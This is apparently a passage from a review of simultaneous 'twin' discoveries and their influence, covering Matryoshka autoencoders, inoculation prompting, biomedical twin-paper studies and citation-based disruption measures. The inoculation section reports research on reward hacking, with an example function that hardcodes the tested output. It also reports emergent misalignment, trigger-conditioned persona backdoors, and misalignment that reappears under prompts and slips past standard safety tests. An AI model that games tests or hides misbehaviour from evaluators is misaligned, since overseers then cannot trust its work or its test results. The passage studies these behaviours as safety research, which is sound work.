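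The largest use was at Google DeepMind. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) released autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters, in *Gemma Scope 2*. They used JumpReLU instead of BatchTopK, and *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions only "a version of Matryoshka loss". The technical report describes using the first latents of each dictionary as the starting point for training models that span several layers. This makes sense only if the dictionary is ordered, so this version of the loss came from the December idea and not from the CLIP paper. The announcement links to the post by Bussmann's group. However, Nanda co-wrote that post, the joint paper and the Gemma Scope 2 report, so his involvement, rather than the post, could explain the choice.

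The best evidence that Nabeshima's version influenced later research concerns a flaw in the method. A reader noticed that the parent latents in Nabeshima's artificial-data experiment pointed slightly towards their children, then trained an autoencoder with only one latent on similar data and saw the same mixing. A single latent has to reconstruct "elephant" alone, so its best direction is not exactly the parent direction p. Tilting it by a small angle θ towards the child direction c adds about θ² to the error on other words that start with E but removes about 2θ from the error on "elephant", so a small enough tilt reduces the average error.

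Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that hedging gets worse as dictionaries get narrower. Nesting reduces absorption but increases hedging, because its smallest dictionaries are narrow. They proposed giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. When each dictionary had about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one, the autoencoder did better than both the equally weighted and the standard versions on several measures. The joint paper had tried a steeper reduction and found that it increased absorption.

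*Feature Hedging* uses fixed sizes and BatchTopK, as Bussmann's group did, but investigates a problem that first appeared in Nabeshima's experiment. It is hard to credit either post with the whole line of work. Nabeshima had adapted the artificial data from Chanin's earlier study of absorption, so Chanin might well have found hedging without either post.

### How the merger affected follow-on research

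In December 2024 the two versions could have led to separate lines of work. Nabeshima's open questions were how to sample the sizes, how to weight the losses, and whether nested dictionaries help trace circuits. Bussmann's group wanted to understand the strange probing results and find the best number and sizes of nested dictionaries. The two versions were separate for only about three months, too short for many outsiders to build on either one.

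The joint paper gave later researchers one name to cite and one main method. Its code for fixed sizes with BatchTopK went into the library that Marks and Mueller had started, while Nabeshima's code for the artificial data stayed in a separate repository. Someone who wanted a nested autoencoder for a large model could therefore use fixed sizes without choosing between the versions. Sampled sizes remained mostly an appendix experiment, even though they address absorption within a group, a problem that fixed sizes leave unsolved.

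Fixed sizes would probably have become the usual choice even without the merger, because Bussmann's group had tested them on a larger model with a public benchmark. But separate papers would have given Nabeshima a stronger reason to keep developing the sampled version, and others a reason to compare the two versions on more than one set of measures. The merged paper showed Nabeshima's artificial-data experiment to readers who might otherwise have seen only the Gemma results.

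## Inoculation prompting: two papers released together in October 2025

In October 2025, two groups published papers on the same day about an odd way to fine-tune language models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. If the examples show a behaviour the developer doesn't want, such as cheating on tests, including an instruction to cheat in every training prompt can make the model cheat less once the instruction is gone. Both groups called this inoculation prompting and used the name as their paper's main title. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) worked in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. Unlike the two Matryoshka groups, they did not merge their work.

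### How independent the papers were

In a footnote to their joint announcement, *Inoculation prompting*, the groups explained that they had learned of each other's work too late for a merger to make sense, so they coordinated the name and the release instead. Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that Daniel Tan suggested the name after they discovered the overlap. The shared name and date are therefore not evidence of a coincidence. The claim that the research was independent rests on the groups' word, but the main experiments support it, since they share no models or training data.

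The groups did have a common source, a paper by Jan Betley and others from earlier in 2025. It described emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour behaves badly elsewhere. Their model learned to write insecure code without telling the user, then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. This did not happen when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. That control experiment was already close to inoculation prompting, and Tan and a colleague, Niels Warncke, had co-written the paper. Samuel Marks, a co-author of Wichers's paper, also gave Tan's group feedback.

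A third paper that month, by Ariana Azarbal and others, applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training reinforces the ones that score well. Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Nevan Wichers worked on both this paper and Wichers's, so it was not an independent discovery.

### One training example

Wichers's coding experiment shows how the method works:

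1. A prompt asks for a function that gets the first element of each sublist. It includes one test: given [[1, 2], [3]], the function should return [1, 3].
2. The example response is a function that returns [1, 3] whatever the input. It passes the test without solving the problem, which is a case of reward hacking.
3. The researchers add a sentence to the prompt, telling the model to write code that works on this test and fails on all other inputs. They leave the response unchanged.
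4. They fine-tune the model on many such pairs.
5. They ask the model for new functions, without the added sentence.

Both groups explain the effect similarly. Fine-tuning changes a model more when the example responses differ more from what the model would have produced. Without the added sentence, the model would usually try to solve the problem, so training has to make it more inclined to cheat in general. The added sentence already makes the model inclined to cheat, so training changes it less.

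Wichers and colleagues turned this into a rough formula. If T measures how strongly a model shows some trait, then

T_after − T_before = k (T_data − T_instructed)

T_before and T_after are the trait's levels under an ordinary prompt, before and after training. T_data is its level in the training examples, and T_instructed is its level in the untrained model with the added instruction. The factor k is the share of the change that carries over from the training prompt to the ordinary one. Suppose the model starts at 10 on a scale of 100, the data are at 80, and k = 1. Ordinary training raises the trait by 70, to 80. With an instruction that brings the untrained model to 60, training raises the trait by 20, to 30.

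The formula suggests that developers can choose an instruction with little compute by trying several on the untrained model and picking the one that produces the most bad behaviour. Across four settings, the amount of bad behaviour an instruction produced correlated with its success at between 0.57 and 0.90. The formula also applies to traits the developer wants. In one test, the training data were both empathetic and playful, and the group inoculated against playfulness. The model learned neither trait, probably because an instruction to be playful already makes responses more empathetic.

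Tan and colleagues tested the explanation differently. They first taught a small model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish, then fine-tuned it on capitalized Spanish answers with the instruction "You are Bob." This inoculated against Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak it. The same procedure worked less well with Alice, an assistant who spoke in capitals. The instruction therefore seems to work through what the model already associates with it, although not reliably.

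### Two framings

Tan's group presented the method as a way to make learning selective. Training data often show several traits at once, and a developer may want the model to learn only some of them. Wichers's group started from the problem of imperfect oversight. The tests or human ratings used in training may reward the wrong thing, and fixing them can be expensive or impossible, so the group proposed changing the instructions to match what training rewards.

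This second framing had its own theory. In the comments on the joint announcement, a member of Wichers's group explained that the original hope was to keep the model obedient, since a model that cheats when told to is still following instructions. After seeing the results, that person came to think the method worked mainly by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training did not strengthen a cheating persona. This explanation is closer to one based on traits than to one based on obedience.

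The framings also overlap more than is apparent from the abstracts. One of Tan's datasets consisted of reward hacking. Azarbal had led work on "selective generalization" a few months earlier, and Wichers's group took one of their four datasets from that work. But the groups had different aims. Wichers and colleagues point out that Tan's group did not measure whether inoculated models can still learn new capabilities. Tan's group did check that the models kept their general knowledge and learned the narrow behaviour in the data, but in the misalignment experiments that behaviour was usually undesirable, such as writing insecure code.

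### What Tan's group found

The simplest experiment used maths problems with answers in capitalized Spanish. After training on them, GPT-4.1 also used Spanish and capitals in ordinary conversation. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost always answered in English afterwards and still often used capitals, though less than without inoculation. The result also depended on the test prompt. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered in capitalized English 35% of the time when told only that it was a helpful assistant, and 75% of the time when also told to be concise.

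The group's main practical test was on emergent misalignment, which it produced with three datasets: insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated misaligned answers in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. On the insecure code, neither a meaningless string nor a harmless sentence about writing code worked, and "You are evil" was much less effective than "You are malicious".

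In another test, the group told a model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. After fine-tuning on those lists, GPT-4.1 named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%. Instructions that mentioned owls, even one to hate them, prevented this increase, but an instruction to love birds did not. These results fit poorly with the idea that an instruction has to describe the unwanted trait. The group suspected that the model had learned something about the word "owl" itself.

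### What Wichers's group found

Wichers's group used small public models and tried several instructions in each setting. For its main baseline, the group trained the model normally and added a request for good behaviour only at test time.

| Model | Wanted skill | Unwanted behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B base | writing Python functions | passing only the visible test | two of four instructions gave more correct solutions than before training, although every example cheated |
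| Llama 3 8B Instruct | rating restaurant reviews | giving higher ratings to reviews that mention ambiance | the best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Gemma 2B Instruct | finding greatest common divisors | agreeing with a user's wrong answer | most instructions that treated the user as correct reduced agreement, usually with a small loss of accuracy |
| Qwen2-7B base | writing persuasive replies on Reddit | harassment | four of five instructions did better than the baseline |

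Irrelevant instructions, such as not to write C#, did much worse than relevant ones. But the method was brittle here too. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it far less effective. Instructions to praise the user reduced praise but not agreement. The rule for choosing instructions failed on the Qwen2 coding model, which never cheated on request before training. Some of the instructions still worked on that model.

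The method had other drawbacks. Inoculation made two of six models more likely to misbehave when asked to, and preliminary tests suggested that the benefit shrinks with longer training. When the group applied the method to harmless Reddit data, the model became worse at following instructions, though this did not happen with harmless code.

The papers conflict on how to handle data that are only partly bad. In one of Tan's datasets, half the examples paired insecure code with a trigger in the prompt, and the other half had secure code and no trigger. A general instruction to be evil did little to stop the trigger from producing misaligned answers, while one that mentioned an unusual token worked well. A member of Tan's group concluded in the comments on the joint announcement that an instruction has to fit all the data. Wichers replied that a single instruction to cheat had worked well on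 an even mixture of cheating and correct code. The trigger may explain the difference, because it let Tan's model learn when to misbehave, and Wichers's data had no such cue.

### Reinforcement learning

Neither October paper tested reinforcement learning, and both groups left it to future work. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, about models that learned to cheat on the company's own coding tasks and then behaved badly elsewhere. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation prompting reduced the misalignment in that study by 75–90%.

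The Anthropic study combined the two versions, in a sense. It examined cheating on coding tests, as Wichers did, and measured harm by emergent misalignment, as Tan did. But both topics were older than the October papers, and a project of this kind was probably well under way by then. None of the study's authors had co-written either paper, though two of Wichers's co-authors worked at Anthropic. It is therefore unclear whether the method came from one version, both, or discussions inside the company.

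Two other projects on reinforcement learning are no easier to assign to one of the October papers. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, took their question from the Anthropic study, not directly from either October paper. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares inoculation prompting with penalties for cheating. It uses a coding task whose tests the model can overwrite and a medical task that partly rewards flattery. Both tasks resemble settings that Wichers used, but they are also common examples of reward hacking.

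### Behaviour that comes back

Tan and colleagues had noticed that inoculated models still misbehaved under some prompts. Even "You write secure code" brought back some misaligned answers in a model trained on insecure code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) followed this up in *Conditional misalignment*, using the same data and "malicious, evil" instruction. Their inoculated GPT-4.1 seemed well behaved on standard tests but gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did this.

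They also used a dataset that leads GPT-4.1 to adopt Hitler's persona when a question includes a certain formatting request. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers to such questions. Most of the inoculated models almost never did so under an ordinary prompt, but they did nearly every time when the prompt included the instruction used in training. An instruction with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also led to the persona in many answers.

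This project took its question, data and instruction from Tan's version. It took a further question from Anthropic's study, whether the problem persists when a model trains on its own responses, as in reinforcement learning. For GPT-4.1 the problem became smaller, with the training instruction producing misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's responses. Wichers's group had also tested inoculated models with bad instructions, but only with direct requests for harmful behaviour. Those tests were relevant to misuse, while Tan's were relevant to whether safety tests can miss a problem.

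*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) continues this line of research. In experiments on Qwen2.5 models, the prompts that brought a behaviour back most strongly also produced activations close to those produced by the training prompts. Similarity in activations predicted the behaviour's return better than similarity in wording, but the evidence is only correlational. Perhaps because of such results, the title of the conference version of Tan's paper, listed by ML Anthology, uses the milder "can reduce" instead of "can suppress" for the instruction's effect on a trait's expression.

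### How much of the effect is inoculation

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, raised a more basic objection. They had co-written Tan's paper, but they took their seven test settings from both versions. They argued that any fixed sentence in the training prompts can become a cue for everything the model learns. If the sentence is missing at test time, the model shows less of every trait, and a researcher may mistake this for successful inoculation. This corresponds to a small k in Wichers's formula. Wichers's group had estimated k at close to 1, but only for a few pairs of traits in one model.

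In several settings, irrelevant sentences such as a fact about Venus suppressed traits, but they made the Spanish and capitals habits spread more. Inoculation often weakened the wanted trait as well as the unwanted one. Rewording the instruction in thousands of ways, so that no fixed sentence could serve as a cue, usually restored the wanted trait but often brought back some of the unwanted one. Riché and Warncke still think inoculation is mostly genuine when it works well.

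Their results weaken both papers but do not show which is more affected. Their attempt to repeat Wichers's coding experiment was inconclusive, and on the Reddit data their untrained model was already much more persuasive than Wichers's had been. They also mostly used weaker models than GPT-4.1, with one training run per condition.

### Repairs and replacements

*Inoculation Adapters* replaces the instruction with a small set of weights trained to produce the unwanted behaviour. The developer attaches these weights during fine-tuning and removes them afterwards. The project came from Tan's group, kept the selective-learning question, and used Tan's general instruction as one of its baselines. But one main reason for the new method was Wichers's finding that an instruction works best if it already produces the behaviour. Riché and colleagues therefore tested three cases in which an instruction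 could not produce the behaviour, including a cipher that the model did not know. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods in these cases, while the adapters did well. The adapters' advantage was uncertain when averaged over all nine settings.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the dispute over partly bad data. Gillioz from Wichers's paper and Tan and Riché from the other were co-authors. It took the selective-learning question from Tan's paper and cited Wichers's empathy experiment as a case where a model lost a wanted trait. Its method gives varied ordinary prompts to a small set of clean examples and the bad instruction to all the others. The clean examples are 5% of the data, but they are repeated in training until they make up 25%. In all six settings, the unwanted behaviour appeared less often under unrelated prompts than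 with standard inoculation, and on average the models kept more of the wanted trait.

Their results partly support both sides of the dispute. Putting the bad instruction on clean examples did little to weaken the suppression of bad behaviour, much as Wichers had found. But giving those examples different prompts worked better on average. This method resembles a proposal a member of Tan's group made in the 2025 comments, to pair bad prompts with bad behaviour and good prompts with good behaviour.

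O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, also started from selective learning, and one of them had co-written Tan's paper. They wanted to replace the instruction with a made-up token so that ordinary prompts would not accidentally resemble it. Tan's group had found that meaningless strings do not work, so O'Brien's group first trained the model on documents that explained the token. In a model with 120 billion parameters, the same prompts led to risky advice in 49% of answers without the documents and 21% with them. Ordinary inoculation prompting, for which they credit both 2025 papers, did better. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* finds that the technique still works on models whose earlier training data were chosen to encourage good behaviour, but the question it tests is not specific to either version.

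### Too early to see a split

The work on behaviour that comes back is the strongest case for steering. It passes the tests of difference and tracing, because it reuses Tan's data and instruction to pursue a result that Tan's group had reported. It has more difficulty with the counterfactual test, because Tan and Betley were already studying emergent misalignment before either paper existed and would probably have examined any proposed cure for it. The influence of Wichers's rule on *Inoculation Adapters* is better evidence in one respect, because the rule influenced people who had written the other version. But Riché and Warncke had also found independently that inoculation works poorly on models that don't follow instructions well.

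Thirteen months is too short to show whether the two papers will lead to separate lines of research. Most of the later work that can be traced in detail involves people from Tan's group, so their paper's influence is hard to separate from their own plans. Few outsiders have built on either paper in a way that shows a preference for one. The two teams have also read and tested each other's work since the release, and by September 2026 some of their members were writing papers together.

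## Twin papers in the life sciences: who builds on which version

In each case so far, a version's influence has been hard to separate from that of the people and organisations behind it. The two inoculation prompting papers, for instance, differed in their authors, models, data and aims. Several researchers have addressed this by collecting dozens or even thousands of twin papers and comparing them all in the same way, so that the peculiarities of any one pair matter less. Most of these studies concern biology and medicine. They usually measure follow-on work by citations in patents, where inventors list earlier research relevant to their invention.

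### Finding twins by joint citation

Nobody can read millions of papers to see which ones report the same discovery. Michaël Bikard's solution builds on Susan Cozzens's finding that a field's citations show how it has divided the credit. In the dispute she studied, four teams shared the credit for the opiate receptor, and the scientists she interviewed thought of fair citation as a moral obligation. Bikard (2013), in *Essays on the Production and Commercialization of New Scientific Knowledge*, turned Cozzens's finding into an algorithm:

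1. Take the 42,106 research articles that 15 leading journals published between 2000 and 2010, and list every paper they cite.
2. Keep pairs of cited papers that appear together in at least one reference list, have no author in common, came out at most one calendar year apart and have at least five citations each. This left 449,417 pairs.
3. For each pair, divide the number of articles that cite both papers by the number that cite either. Keep the pair if the result is above 50%. This left 2,320.
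4. Search the text of the articles that cite both papers, and keep the pair only if the two citations are always side by side, usually in the same bracket. This left 720.

If 60 articles cite one paper, 50 cite the other and 40 of these cite both, the result in step 3 is 40/(60 + 50 − 40), or 57%. Step 4 is needed because an article can cite two papers for different points. The 720 pairs contain 1,246 papers on 578 discoveries, some of which had three or more versions.

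Most of the pairs look like twins. They appeared 1.8 months apart on average, and 267 pairs were in the same issue of the same journal. Bikard asked ten randomly chosen discoverers how they made their discovery, and nine mentioned the other team without prompting. The tenth said angrily that someone had stolen his idea. Joint citation therefore shows that a field has divided the credit, but it doesn't prove that the teams worked independently. Bikard later released a public dataset with *Idea twins* (2020), which Clancy puts at 10,927 pairs.

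In three papers from 2003, teams in La Jolla, Philadelphia and Seattle all found that killer T cells, a kind of immune cell, can respond to a first infection without help from another kind, helper T cells. But if the helpers were absent the first time, the killer cells respond poorly when the same infection returns. All three titles mention both the help and the memory of the earlier infection. A reader would learn much the same thing from any of them, which was not true of the two sparse autoencoder papers of 2023.

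### Company papers and university papers

Companies tend to study more practical questions than universities do, so their papers would probably get more patent citations even if inventors didn't care where a paper came from. Comparing twin papers removes most of this difference, because both report the same finding. *Made in Academia* (Bikard, 2018) covers 39 discoveries, each made independently by at least one company team and at least one university team. The teams reported them in 90 papers, which inventors cited in 479 patents within five years. Bikard left out patents from the organisations that had made the discoveries.

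One of these patents belonged to X-Ceptor, a San Diego company that invented a treatment for obesity and other diseases in 2001. Two teams had traced the obesity of a strain of diabetic mice to a mutation in one gene. X-Ceptor's inventors cited the paper from Millennium Pharmaceuticals but not the one from Rockefeller University. To find out whether such choices follow a pattern, Bikard estimated a model of this form:

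log-odds that a patent cites a paper = γ + αA + βX

A is 1 for a university paper and 0 for a company paper. X stands for other traits of the paper, such as its journal and country. γ covers everything the twins share, including how relevant the discovery is to that patent, so it cancels out in a comparison between them. The estimate of α was −0.67, so the odds of citation for a university paper were about half those for its company twin.

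The overall gap is smaller because many inventors cited both papers. Of 100 typical patents, about 43 cite both papers, 38 cite only the company's and 19 cite only the university's. The company's paper therefore gets 81 citations and the university's 62, or 23% fewer.

This could still reflect differences between the papers themselves, so Bikard checked how similar they were. On average the twins came out 2.2 months apart, and 24 of the 39 discoveries appeared in back-to-back papers. PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, included 37 of the sets, and its measure of shared wording ranked the twins within ten places of each other in 33 of them. Ten postdoctoral researchers also read the papers, three to each set, without knowing who had written them, and described the main differences. Bikard recorded a difference if even one reader noticed it.

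| Compared with its twin, the paper | Company papers | University papers |
|---|---|---|
| is more detailed | 17% | 45% |
| has richer theory | 7% | 8% |
| is more sophisticated | 7% | 6% |
| puts more emphasis on practical uses | 22% | 16% |
| is clearer | 5% | 4% |

Only the difference in detail was statistically significant, and it can't explain the gap. Inventors were more likely to cite the more detailed paper, which should have favored the university papers. The gap also remained when Bikard excluded the least similar twins.

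Of the measures in these studies, emphasis on practical uses comes closest to capturing framing. Papers with this emphasis had about 1.8 times the odds of citation before Bikard controlled for where the papers came from, and 1.6 times afterwards, when the difference was no longer statistically significant. Only about 17 of the 90 papers had this emphasis, so an effect of framing could easily have gone undetected.

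Bikard's interviews suggest that inventors distrust university results. A senior scientist at a biotechnology company said people in the industry expect academic findings to fail when they try to repeat them. The gap was largest in patents that followed within a year of the papers and smaller after four or five years, as expected if doubts fade once others have confirmed a finding, but the sample is too small to be sure of that trend.

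The 23% gap is good evidence that inventors paid more attention to company papers, but it is less clear that this changed what they invented. US patent rules don't require inventors to cite a second paper that discloses the same thing. Bikard's interviewees said they cited whichever one came to mind first, and one compared citing to checking a box. X-Ceptor's inventors might have developed the same treatment if they had read only the Rockefeller paper.

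### Location, gender and personal ties

Later studies used the same approach to examine other factors. In *Bridging Academia and Industry*, Bikard and Marx (2019) asked whether companies give more attention to university research from industrial hubs, places where many companies patent in the same technical field. Among about ten million articles, those from hubs were twice as likely to be cited in company patents, even after accounting for how applied they were. Hubs might attract better scientists, so Bikard and Marx also compared papers reporting the same discovery, using 147 simultaneous discoveries reported in 316 papers. Companies again favoured the version from a hub, and the distance between the company and the scientists did not explain the preference. The hub papers were not presented in a more practical way than their twins.

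The author's gender also matters. Bikard and Fernandez-Mateo (2022), in *Standing on the Shoulders of (Male) Giants*, compared papers in which a man and a woman reported nearly the same discovery at around the same time. The women's papers received 37% fewer patent citations, which Bikard and Fernandez-Mateo attribute to inventors paying more attention to research by men. The women published follow-on papers as often as the men and in better journals, but inventors used those papers much less too. The disadvantage therefore seems to be tied to the author and to carry over to later papers.

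*Harnessing Academic Science for Corporate Technology*, a study of personal networks in *Organization Science*, mapped the connections among nearly all academic life scientists and the company inventors named on US patents. It then used twin papers from separate university teams to see which version inventors cited. Inventors were more likely to cite a team's version if they knew its scientists, but only if the connection was direct or through one other person. The effect was strongest when the inventors were active researchers themselves, with expertise close to the scientists'. Feynman diagrams also spread mainly through personal contact.

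Marx and Hsu (2020), in *Revisiting the Entrepreneurial Commercialization of Academic Science*, extended the method to all fields of science and found 23,851 twin papers on 11,923 discoveries. They wanted to know which academic teams turn their discoveries into startups. In an ordinary comparison of papers, teams with more venture capital invested nearby were more likely to found startups, as earlier research had found. Among twins, local venture capital made no detectable difference. A likely reason is that scientists with commercially promising projects gather where venture capital is available, an example of the common-cause problem.

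Among the twins, the chance of a startup was still about 4 percentage points higher if someone on the team had previously worked with a prolific academic entrepreneur. That is a large increase, because Marx and Hsu found only 228 cases of commercialization, about 1% of all the papers. Teams that were more interdisciplinary were also more likely to start companies, a pattern that did not appear in the ordinary comparison.

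These studies can show that a discovery's source affects who uses it, but they do not test whether describing the same discovery differently would lead readers to do different follow-on research.

### More papers and fewer patents

In *When Collaboration Bridges Institutions*, Bikard, Vakili and Teodoridis (2019) came closer to the question of direction by asking what kind of work the discoverers did next. They studied 33 discoveries reported in 72 papers. For each discovery, at least one academic team had worked with a company and at least one had not. They followed each paper's corresponding author, who was always an academic and usually the senior scientist, and counted that person's later papers that cited the discovery and later patents that built on it.

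Scientists with a company partner went on to publish 37% more papers based on the discovery than those without one, or nearly eight more on an average of 21. They also had far fewer patents. The difference in papers came from discoveries with high commercial potential, where it was 54%, and from partnerships with companies more than ten years old, where it was 67%. Bikard and colleagues attribute this to a division of labour in which the company handles commercial development and the academic concentrates on the science. If so, two teams with nearly the same finding would do different kinds of follow-on work as well as different amounts.

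The evidence that scientists with company partners publish more follow-on papers is fairly good. Before the discovery, they had, if anything, published less than their counterparts, so the result doesn't seem to come from companies choosing the most productive academics. They also didn't publish less on other subjects afterwards. Money alone doesn't seem to explain the result. In a larger sample of 540 discoveries, scientists who had only received a company grant published no more follow-on papers than those who had not. But the difference before statistical adjustment is modest. The scientist with a company partner published more follow-on papers in only 59% of cases.

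The patent result is much weaker. The main model's estimated reduction is over 99%, but only about 22% of the scientists had any follow-on patents. When Bikard and colleagues compared only whether scientists had patented, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and they warn against relying on the size of the difference. The patents may also have moved to the company partner, since in 40% of cases the company obtained a patent that cited the joint discovery. If so, the partnership changed who did the commercial work but not necessarily whether anyone did it. In his 2013 thesis, Bikard found that company teams produced more than three times as many inventions from their discoveries as the academics who had made the same discoveries.

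It is also hard to say whether the partnership or the paper made the difference. One pair in the sample concerns how HIV leaves an infected cell. A Harvard team reported that the protein AIP1 binds to part of the virus and helps it get out. The other team, from Utah and Heidelberg with the company Myriad, also reported the role of AIP1, but as part of a network of 22 candidate proteins and 43 interactions. Researchers could draw many more experiments from the second paper. Bikard and colleagues assume that twin teams have the same opportunities afterwards, but the differences between these two papers could have led to different amounts of later work.

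The discoverers also wrote these later papers themselves, so the common-cause problem is the same as with Anthropic's work after *Towards Monosemanticity*. The partnership predates the paper, so it is more likely than the paper to have caused the difference.

### The same genes on different terms

The two versions of the human genome had almost identical content but different terms of access. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990 and required its laboratories to post new sequences online within 24 hours. Celera, a private company, started sequencing in 1999 and released a draft in 2001. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, identified 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total, that for a time only Celera had sequenced. The public project had also sequenced all of them by 2003.

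In the meantime, anyone could look at Celera's data, and academics could use it for free in non-commercial research. But users could not redistribute it, and anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, although they knew the same sequences would soon be free. Researchers who study language models face a similar division between models they can download and models they can't.

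By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers on each Celera gene, compared with 2.1 on each of the other genes sequenced in 2001. About 3% of the Celera genes had led to a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others. This comparison is not entirely fair, because the public project deliberately started with some genes of known medical importance. Williams therefore made two further comparisons.

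The first followed each gene over time. The number of new papers about a Celera gene rose in the year after the gene became public, and stayed higher. Williams estimated that Celera's terms had reduced publications by about 0.11 per gene per year, when the average for all genes was about 0.25.

The second comparison was among Celera genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them again in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which genes would be sequenced later, so the order was probably close to random with respect to their value. The number of new papers on the two groups soon became similar, but scientists continued to know less about how the later group affects health and other traits, as if a year of research had been permanently lost. Across all the comparisons, Williams estimates the reduction in research and product development at roughly 20 to 30%.

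This is the strongest evidence in these studies that a version affected later research. It largely passes the counterfactual test, because Williams could observe the same gene before and after the free version arrived. It also supports Merton's view that a second discovery need not be superfluous, though for a reason he did not stress. Sequencing a gene again revealed little that Celera didn't already know, but it let scientists use the information on better terms. Williams does not claim that the world would have been better off without Celera, since competition from the company may have sped up the public project.

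The figures in Williams's genome study don't show whether the missing research on Celera's genes was lost or whether scientists did some of it on free genes instead. She also cites a study by Fiona Murray and others on genetically engineered mice to which DuPont held rights. When those rights were relaxed, citations to papers on the affected mice rose by 20 to 40%. Murray and her colleagues also found evidence that the restrictions had made experiments less varied.

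### Twins that joint citation misses

Bikard's method uses later citations to decide which papers are twins, so it can exclude the pairs whose versions had the most different effects. Suppose 100 articles cite each of two papers and 70 cite both. The overlap is 70/130, or 54%, and the pair qualifies. If the first paper also starts a new line of research that produces 60 more articles that cite it but not the second, the overlap falls to 70/190, or 37%, and the pair drops out of the dataset.

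Even the four opiate receptor papers that inspired the method might not have met its criteria, because only 47% of the 510 articles that cited at least one of them cited more than one of the teams. Bikard chose strict criteria to avoid including false twins, and in interviews he found several simultaneous discoveries that were missing from the list. The strictness matters less for his work on patents, because patent citations play no part in the selection. Inventors' choices can differ a great deal even if scientists always cite two papers together. But the dataset would be poorly suited to finding scientific fields that diverged after starting from the same result.

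The selection also favours papers with similar framings, because later authors can most easily cite both twins in one bracket, in support of one statement, when the papers answer the same question. Two groups that reach the same mathematics from different questions may have separate readers who seldom need to cite both. *All roads lead to Rome* (2024) compares the references and citations of such a pair. One is a method from 2000 for working out population structure from genetic data, and the other is latent Dirichlet allocation, a 2003 method for finding topics in collections of text. They use essentially the same statistical model, but Bikard's algorithm would reject them on their dates alone.

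## Citation maps: do independent versions have the same descendants?

Patent citations show which of two versions inventors prefer, but not whether scientists take the versions in different directions. Studying that requires comparing the versions' descendants, meaning the papers that cite each version, the papers that cite those, and so on.

### Counting shared citations

Suppose 100 papers cite one version of a discovery, 80 cite the other, and 50 papers cite both. By Bikard's measure, the overlap is 50 out of the 130 papers that cite either version, or 38%. This number depends partly on how often each version is cited. Even if every paper that cited the second version also cited the first, the overlap would be only 80%. Dividing by the smaller total avoids this problem and gives 50/80, or 63%. The two sets of descendants can therefore look mostly separate or mostly shared, depending on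 the measure.

Many papers cite both 2023 autoencoder papers but follow Anthropic's recipe, so a joint citation doesn't show that both versions influenced the later work. A researcher may also add a reference only because a reviewer asked for it. The position of the citations helps a little. *The Closer the Better* (2017) compared pairs of papers cited together in four journals and found that pairs cited closer together had more similar texts. But similar content is not evidence of which paper the citing author used.

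Counting direct citations also misses indirect influence. A student may learn a method from a later paper that uses it and never cite either original.

### Past and future vectors

Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2026), developed a method that includes indirect links. They had posted a first version in 2025. Their main aim was to improve the disruption index, a measure of how far a paper turns a field away from earlier work:

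D = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

Here n_i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, n_j the number that cite both, and n_k the number that cite only the references. The index can mislead for twins because a single citation from one to the other can by itself make their scores very different. In the example above, suppose that the second version cites the first and that nobody cites any other reference of either paper. The first version scores 100/100, or 1. For the second, n_i is 30, n_j is 50 and n_k is 50, so it scores −20/130, or −0.15.

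*Measuring Disruption and Simultaneous Discoveries*, the group's web page about the work, gives a real example. In 1964, François Englert and Robert Brout proposed a mechanism that gives elementary particles mass, and Peter Higgs independently published his version weeks later. Englert and Brout's paper scores 0.15, in the top 2.8% of papers, while Higgs's scores −0.27, in the bottom 0.1%.

The new method borrows a technique from language processing, in which a program learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it:

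1. Start at one paper, follow a citation link at random to another, and continue, recording the chain of papers. Do this many times.
2. Give every paper two vectors, usually of 100 numbers each. The past vector p represents its links to earlier work, and the future vector f represents its links to later work.
3. Take a later paper u and an earlier paper v that are no more than about five steps apart in a chain. Adjust the vectors to increase the probability that the model assigns to finding v among u's ancestors:

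   Pr(v | u) = exp(f_v · p_u) / Σ exp(f_w · p_u), summed over all papers w other than u

4. Repeat this for all the chains.

After training, a paper's future vector points in roughly the same direction as the average of its descendants' past vectors. The new measure of disruption is 1 minus the cosine similarity between this future vector and the paper's own past vector. A low score means the descendants still draw on the older literature, and a high score means the paper has redirected the field. Both of the 1964 papers score 0.96.

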